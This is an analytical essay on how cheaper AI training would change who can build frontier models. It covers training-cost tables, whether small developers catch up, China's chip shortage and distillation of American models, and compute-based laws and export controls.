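Outsiders can't check most of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models, which one would need to estimate r. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety.

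Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. His concern is reasonable if the methods are as effective as METR believes, but the redactions leave the public having to trust METR's judgement on the questions that matter most.

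The information Anthropic had published earlier was not a good substitute. METR found that the company's August risk report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In a separate review of that report, METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

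Evidence from other companies is less dramatic. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their employees use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models could complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly than benchmark-based forecasts had predicted. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures, so he can't rule out a doubling there. But METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and Naam's evidence gives good reason to expect smaller gains on the messier work that makes up much of AI research.

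## Who could build a frontier system if training needed far less compute?

If training took a tenth or a hundredth of the compute, many more organisations could afford a run like Grok 4's. The table starts from the estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4's training and assumes H100-class chips at 30% utilisation and $2 an hour each. It also assumes that the final run uses a tenth of all development compute, roughly OpenAI's share in 2024.

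| | No change | Tenfold cut | Hundredfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁴ |
| H100s needed for a 100-day run | 195,000 | 19,500 | 1,950 |
| Cost of the final run | $940 million | $94 million | $9.4 million |
| Cost of all development compute | $9.4 billion | $940 million | $94 million |

These figures are rough. Epoch AI estimated $490 million for Grok 4, because its estimate implied more useful work from each chip-hour. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the price of a GPU-hour rose by about 30% in early 2026, which would raise $940 million to $1.2 billion. The bottom row also assumes that experiments become cheaper at the same rate as the final run, which might not happen if the new method works only in large runs.

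Very few companies could pay $9.4 billion. OpenAI spent about that much on R&D compute in 2025, Anthropic is now spending at a similar rate, and Google and Meta each own more chips than OpenAI rents. At $940 million, large technology companies outside the leading group and many governments could also pay, but that is still more than four times what Z.ai spent on R&D compute in a year. At $94 million, both Z.ai and MiniMax could pay out of one year's budget. A wealthy university might manage a final training run for $9.4 million, but only if someone else had already worked out how to do it.

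Denain and Wu point out that a company behind the frontier can often learn from the leaders which ideas work, so it should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of its budget on final runs. If that share were 22.6%, as at MiniMax, the full cost after a hundredfold cut would be $42 million instead of $94 million. Z.ai doesn't fit the prediction, since its share is close to OpenAI's.

Some developers already train models at the scale shown in the table's last column. In Epoch AI's data, the Chinese start-up Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost about $11 million on the table's assumptions. The model came out in January 2026 and scores 148 on the ECI, compared with 147 for Grok 4.

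However, Grok 4 probably used its compute inefficiently. A Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, which Alibaba released in the same month, scores 146 with about a hundredth of the compute. GPT-5 is a better comparison. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of it less than six months later, with about an eleventh of the compute. But by April 2026, GPT-5 was no longer at the frontier, because OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, which scores 158.

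### Cheaper training helps the leaders too

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more developers can reach a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that each developer, including those who already spend the most, can achieve more with the same budget.

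Suppose one company spends $10 million on a training run and another spends $1 billion, with equally good methods. At 9 ECI points for every tenfold increase in compute, the second company's model scores 18 points higher. If a new method cuts compute requirements tenfold and both companies adopt it, both models gain 9 points. The first company can now build what used to cost $100 million, but its model is still 18 points behind.

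Pilz and colleagues therefore expect the largest spenders to keep discovering new capabilities first, even as older ones spread. They make an exception for tasks with a performance ceiling, where the leader gains little from going further and others catch up. For example, programs for reading handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a better one would make almost no difference. In direct competition, such as financial trading, a small advantage can instead win most of the reward. An early leader may also keep its customers after losing its technical advantage, because it has become large and familiar.

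Evidence contradicts the basic model's assumption that everyone benefits equally from better methods. Mertens and colleagues found that some developers use compute far more efficiently than others, and methods like the transformer help more in larger runs, so the leaders may gain more than everyone else. But followers can train on the outputs of models that leaders paid to develop, an option the leaders lack because they have no better model to copy. Which effect is larger depends on the method, so a headline figure such as "ten times cheaper" is weak evidence of who will benefit most.

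### Do small budgets eventually catch up?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that developers with small budgets will eventually come close to the leaders, even if the leaders' spending keeps growing exponentially. The argument depends on diminishing returns: as compute grows, the reducible loss in the Chinchilla formula shrinks, which leaves less for a large budget to improve. The difference between a small developer and a leader is

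loss gap = A × (small developer's compute)^(−α) − A × (leader's compute)^(−α),

where both amounts are effective compute, A is 1,070 and α is 0.155.

In their main example, both developers start with $1,000, which buys 10²⁰ FLOP. Each year, better hardware multiplies both developers' effective compute by 1.4, and better algorithms multiply it by 2.8. The small developer keeps spending $1,000 per run, while the leader spends 3.57 times as much each year. The first three columns below come from the formula. The last column converts the same difference in compute into ECI points, using the rule of 9 points per tenfold increase.

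| Years | Leader's spending per run | Gap in loss | Gap in ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.20 | 17 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.18 | 25 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 | 50 |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.03 | 75 |

The gap in loss between the two developers peaks after 3.3 years and then shrinks, but the gap in ECI points never stops growing. Whether the gap eventually narrows therefore depends on which measure better reflects what people want from a model.

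The loss gap may also matter more than its size suggests. Chinchilla's loss was about 0.05 lower than Gopher's, and it scored seven percentage points higher on MMLU, so a gap of 0.09 after ten years would still be easy to notice. After 15 years, the leader would be spending $200 billion on a single run, and it might well have stopped increasing its spending before then.

#### Measures with and without a ceiling

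A year later, several of the same researchers proved in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) that if a measure has an upper limit and never falls as compute grows, the gap between two such developers must eventually close. This is because both scores approach the same limit. If a measure has no upper limit, the gap closes only if the measure grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute (provided that its growth is reasonably regular). The ECI grows with the logarithm of compute, which is fast enough to keep the gap open.

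Their example is two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants each piece to be correct. The success rate can't exceed 100%, so a cheap model will eventually be almost as good as an expensive one. The other engineer wants the agent to complete the longest possible task without help, and task length has no obvious limit.

These two measures can come from the same underlying error rate. If a task has n steps and the model gets each one wrong with probability ε, it completes the whole task half the time when

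n = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(1 − ε).

n is about 69 steps at an error rate of 1% and about 690 at 0.1%. The two models differ by less than one percentage point on a single step, but the more accurate one can complete tasks about ten times as long. In practice, steps aren't independent and agents can correct some of their mistakes, so the relationship is less exact.

Both results can be true at once, as they are in chess. The strongest engines keep improving with more compute and would beat weaker engines. But any cheap smartphone can run an engine that defeats the world champion, so someone who only needs to beat people doesn't need a larger computer.

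The evidence so far doesn't settle whether language models with small training budgets will catch up with the best ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that models with low token prices had been catching up with the best models on MMLU-Pro. When they compared models of fixed size instead, which is closer to their argument about training budgets, the gap seemed to be constant or growing. MMLU-Pro also has a maximum score, so scores would converge there whether or not the argument is right. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether it holds for reinforcement learning, because it assumes that models learn to predict a fixed body of human text.

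Small developers will probably catch up on tasks that only need a good enough model, such as routine translation. There is much less reason to expect this for long projects and for competition between models, the areas the leading companies are now spending money on. Even where the gap closes, it usually widens first, and the leaders could keep a large advantage for years.

### What money for a training run doesn't buy

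A frontier developer has to pay for data, staff and enough chips to serve its users, as well as for the final training run and the experiments that precede it. If training became cheaper, data, staff and serving would make up a larger share of its spending.

Text for pre-training is fairly easy to obtain, but modern post-training also needs difficult tasks with reliable ways to score the answers, and developers pay experts to create many of these tasks. Developers also need staff who can keep thousands of chips working on one model. More than half of the world's top AI researchers studied in China as undergraduates, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, so Chinese developers have a large pool of potential recruits. A country with as many chips but few such researchers would find it much harder to use the chips.

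Serving users can take more compute than training. If 100 million people each used 10,000 tokens a day from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, serving them for 100 days would take as much compute as pre-training the model. A method that cut only training compute would not reduce the compute needed to serve users.

A country can have excellent models and still have a weak AI industry because serving users is expensive. Heim compares chips to production lines in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*. A company with only a few lines can still make one flagship product, but it can't make as many copies or sell them as cheaply as a rival with more lines. By 80,000 Hours' count, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, partly because many of them give their best models away.

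Smaller developers may also find it harder to rent chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started with 20% and their compute quadrupled each year while the world's tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. Epoch AI presents this as an illustration and doubts such growth can last. But if the two companies got even halfway there, a small developer with an efficient method and enough money might still struggle to find chips.

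### How far behind are open and Chinese models?

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware, so releasing one spreads a capability far more widely than reducing the compute needed for training does. The best open-weight models now come mostly from China, so estimates of how far they lag behind the frontier are also rough estimates of China's lag.

| Source | Models compared | Lag |
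|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | open-weight and closed, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American, since 2023 | 7 months on average, range 4–14 |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | open-weight and closed | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 in 2025 |

NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* gives the third estimate. In its longer comparison, Epoch AI found that American companies had built every model at the frontier since 2023. Heim's prediction that China would match American models in 2025 therefore overestimated Chinese progress.

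With a four-month lag, an open model matches a closed model released four months earlier, but it may still be much worse than the newest closed model. The average gap in ECI score was 8 points, which OpenAI took eight and a half months to gain between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Chinese models' lag behind American ones may also be growing again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November 2026, reports that the lag could reach nine months because of tighter controls on chips and on copying. On the testing company Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, the best public American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests, which slightly widened the gap, so these scores can't be compared directly with older ones.

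#### China's shortage of chips

The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours. Diminishing returns explain much of why Chinese models are still only six or seven months behind. At 9 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute, 16 times the compute adds about 11 points. Frontier models have gained about 13 points a year, so 11 points is a lead of about ten months. National totals are a crude guide to individual training runs, and this estimate ignores differences in method, but it is close enough to the actual lag to suggest that a modest efficiency advantage for Chinese developers would explain the difference.

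Satellite images give a more concrete idea of the shortage. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has 81,000 H100-equivalents of computing capacity and a cost of $6.4 billion. Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, according to an Epoch AI comparison reported in Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. The share is about 5% on the higher estimate for Colossus 2 of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI measures the rooftop cooling equipment to work out how much power the building can use, then estimates which chips Huawei could have installed. Power estimates based on the electrical substation and the backup generators were broadly similar.

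At 30% utilisation, repeating Grok 4's training would take about eight months at Horinger and two and a half weeks at Colossus 2. If training needed a tenth of the compute, it would take about 24 days at Horinger, so the site's computing capacity would no longer prevent Huawei from training such a model. But Colossus 2 could then train one every two days, or train a model with far more effective compute.

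China has enough electricity for larger sites. Its main problem is making the chips, especially their high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing speed per gigabyte of memory is expected to grow from nearly 3× to 9×. Multiplying the two advantages puts Huawei's total computing output at about 0.5% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 1% in 2028. Chinese developers have trained large models on domestic chips, but there are too few of these chips.

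### Learning from a rival's model

Chinese developers also compensate for scarce compute by learning from American models. According to Epoch AI, developers with little compute can keep up by improving their methods faster than the leaders, copying the leaders' methods, or using the leaders' models to produce training data. The third approach is a form of distillation that needs only the text of a model's answers, not the probabilities behind them.

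In September 2026, Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its Claude models in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Earlier that year, Anthropic had accused MiniMax of collecting over 13 million exchanges. Several Chinese developers deny that their progress comes from distillation. Anthropic has an interest in the question because it sells competing models and campaigns for tighter controls on China. However, Chinese models measurably resemble American ones and sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT.

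The amount of text is small for pre-training. If the average message had 2,000 tokens, 180 million messages would contain 360 billion tokens, about 1% of what DeepSeek used to pre-train V4-Pro. The text's value is in post-training. American companies now use more than half of their compute for reinforcement learning and related techniques, according to Hindustan Times. A company behind them can train on the resulting answers without repeating the search that produced them. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own best model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

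Any estimate of how much distillation helps is a guess about what would have happened without it. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, a research group in Washington, thinks China's lag of three to six months could almost double without distillation. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the lag at six to seven months and estimates that it would be 13 to 14 if Chinese developers couldn't follow American ones at all. The difference includes every benefit of coming second, such as reading about methods that others have tested and buying similar training tasks at a lower price.

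Better evidence may come soon. Anthropic says that its new defences have cut data collection by 90–99% and may cost it 5–7% of its revenue, though it doesn't expect them to work forever. If distillation matters as much as Khan believes, Chinese models released in 2027 should fall noticeably further behind. But this effect will be hard to separate from that of the new chip controls, which arrived at almost the same time.

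### Laws that count training compute

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

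Both laws assume that training compute is a reasonable sign of what a model can do. It also has practical advantages. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and regulators don't have to agree on what counts as a dangerous ability. But efficiency gains weaken the connection, as Epoch AI's estimates show:

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI score | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
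|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 | yes | no |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 | yes | yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 | yes | no |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 | no | no |

The estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, but only a very large error would change the pattern. The EU's limit covers GPT-4 but not Kimi K2.5, which is far more capable. If training needed a hundredth of the compute, a model as good as Grok 4 would fall below both limits.

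Lawmakers can adjust compute thresholds, but whether a threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. The AI Act lets the European Commission change its threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as those above it. California's law requires a yearly review of its definitions. If lawmakers want to cover only the most advanced models, and frontier compute grows 5× a year, a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP has to rise to about 10²⁸ in three years. If they want to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability, and efficiency improves 3× a year, the limit has to fall to about 4 × 10²⁴ over the same period. A training run of that size would cost about $7 million on the assumptions used above, so the law would apply to many developers.

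Regulators could avoid this problem by testing what models can do, which would let them treat GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 alike. But nobody can test a model before it exists, and a developer may later add abilities through further training. Good tests for dangerous abilities are also hard to design. Compute is therefore still useful for deciding which developers must run tests, as long as regulators can also require them for models below the limit.

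Regulators could instead look at a developer's total spending on AI research. This would reliably cover OpenAI, whose largest training run shrank between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 while its R&D spending nearly doubled. A threshold of $1 billion a year would exclude Z.ai and MiniMax. That is sensible if regulators want to oversee the companies most likely to discover new dangers, but not if they want to stop known dangers from spreading.

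Pilz and colleagues argue that overseeing the largest spenders can address the most severe risks for a time, because dangerous abilities will probably appear in their models first. Governments and companies could prepare defences before others catch up, for instance by using the best models to find and fix software flaws. This works less well where attack is much easier than defence, as may be true of biological weapons. The delay would also last only four to seven months if open-weight models remain that far behind, however strictly the law treats the leading developers.

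#### Export controls on chips

American export controls limit a rival's access to hardware instead of regulating individual models. They are based on the assumption that a country with fewer advanced chips will have weaker AI, or at least less of it. Until recently, a Chinese company could avoid much of their effect by renting chips in another country. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another fifth.

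In November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to close this gap. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will give a company based in China or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The limit applies to linked data centres combined and is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 H100s.

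At 30% utilisation, 750 H100s would need 71 years to repeat Grok 4's training. If training needed a tenth of the compute, they would need seven years, and if it needed a hundredth, about eight and a half months. Efficiency gains therefore weaken a limit on hardware just as they weaken a limit on training compute. The government could lower the hardware limit, but that would affect more ordinary business users.

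Even if the rule removed all the rented and smuggled compute, about 45% of China's total, the direct effect on China's best models might be modest. At 9 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute, losing 45% would lower a model's score by about 2 points, or two months of progress. Small companies would be hurt more than the average company. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have large stocks of Nvidia chips, while start-ups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have less money and must keep releasing models to attract investors. Even Tencent has said its model training will slow down.

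Supporters of export controls expect much larger effects over time. Anthropic argues that stricter controls and measures against distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Council on Foreign Relations researchers also favour keeping the controls. They calculate that selling China three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

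How long such a lead would last again depends on what is being measured. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that controls can only delay a rival where a certain level of performance is enough, because the rival's hardware and methods keep improving too. Reliably helping someone carry out a known type of cyberattack may be an example. Where more compute always brings a further advantage, such as being able to attack or defend more targets at once, controls could preserve the gap for as long as they restrict supply. The Swiss bank UBS expects Chinese companies to make nearly 90% of the country's AI processors by 2028, up from 40% in 2025. By then, China's supply would depend mainly on how many good chips its own factories can produce.
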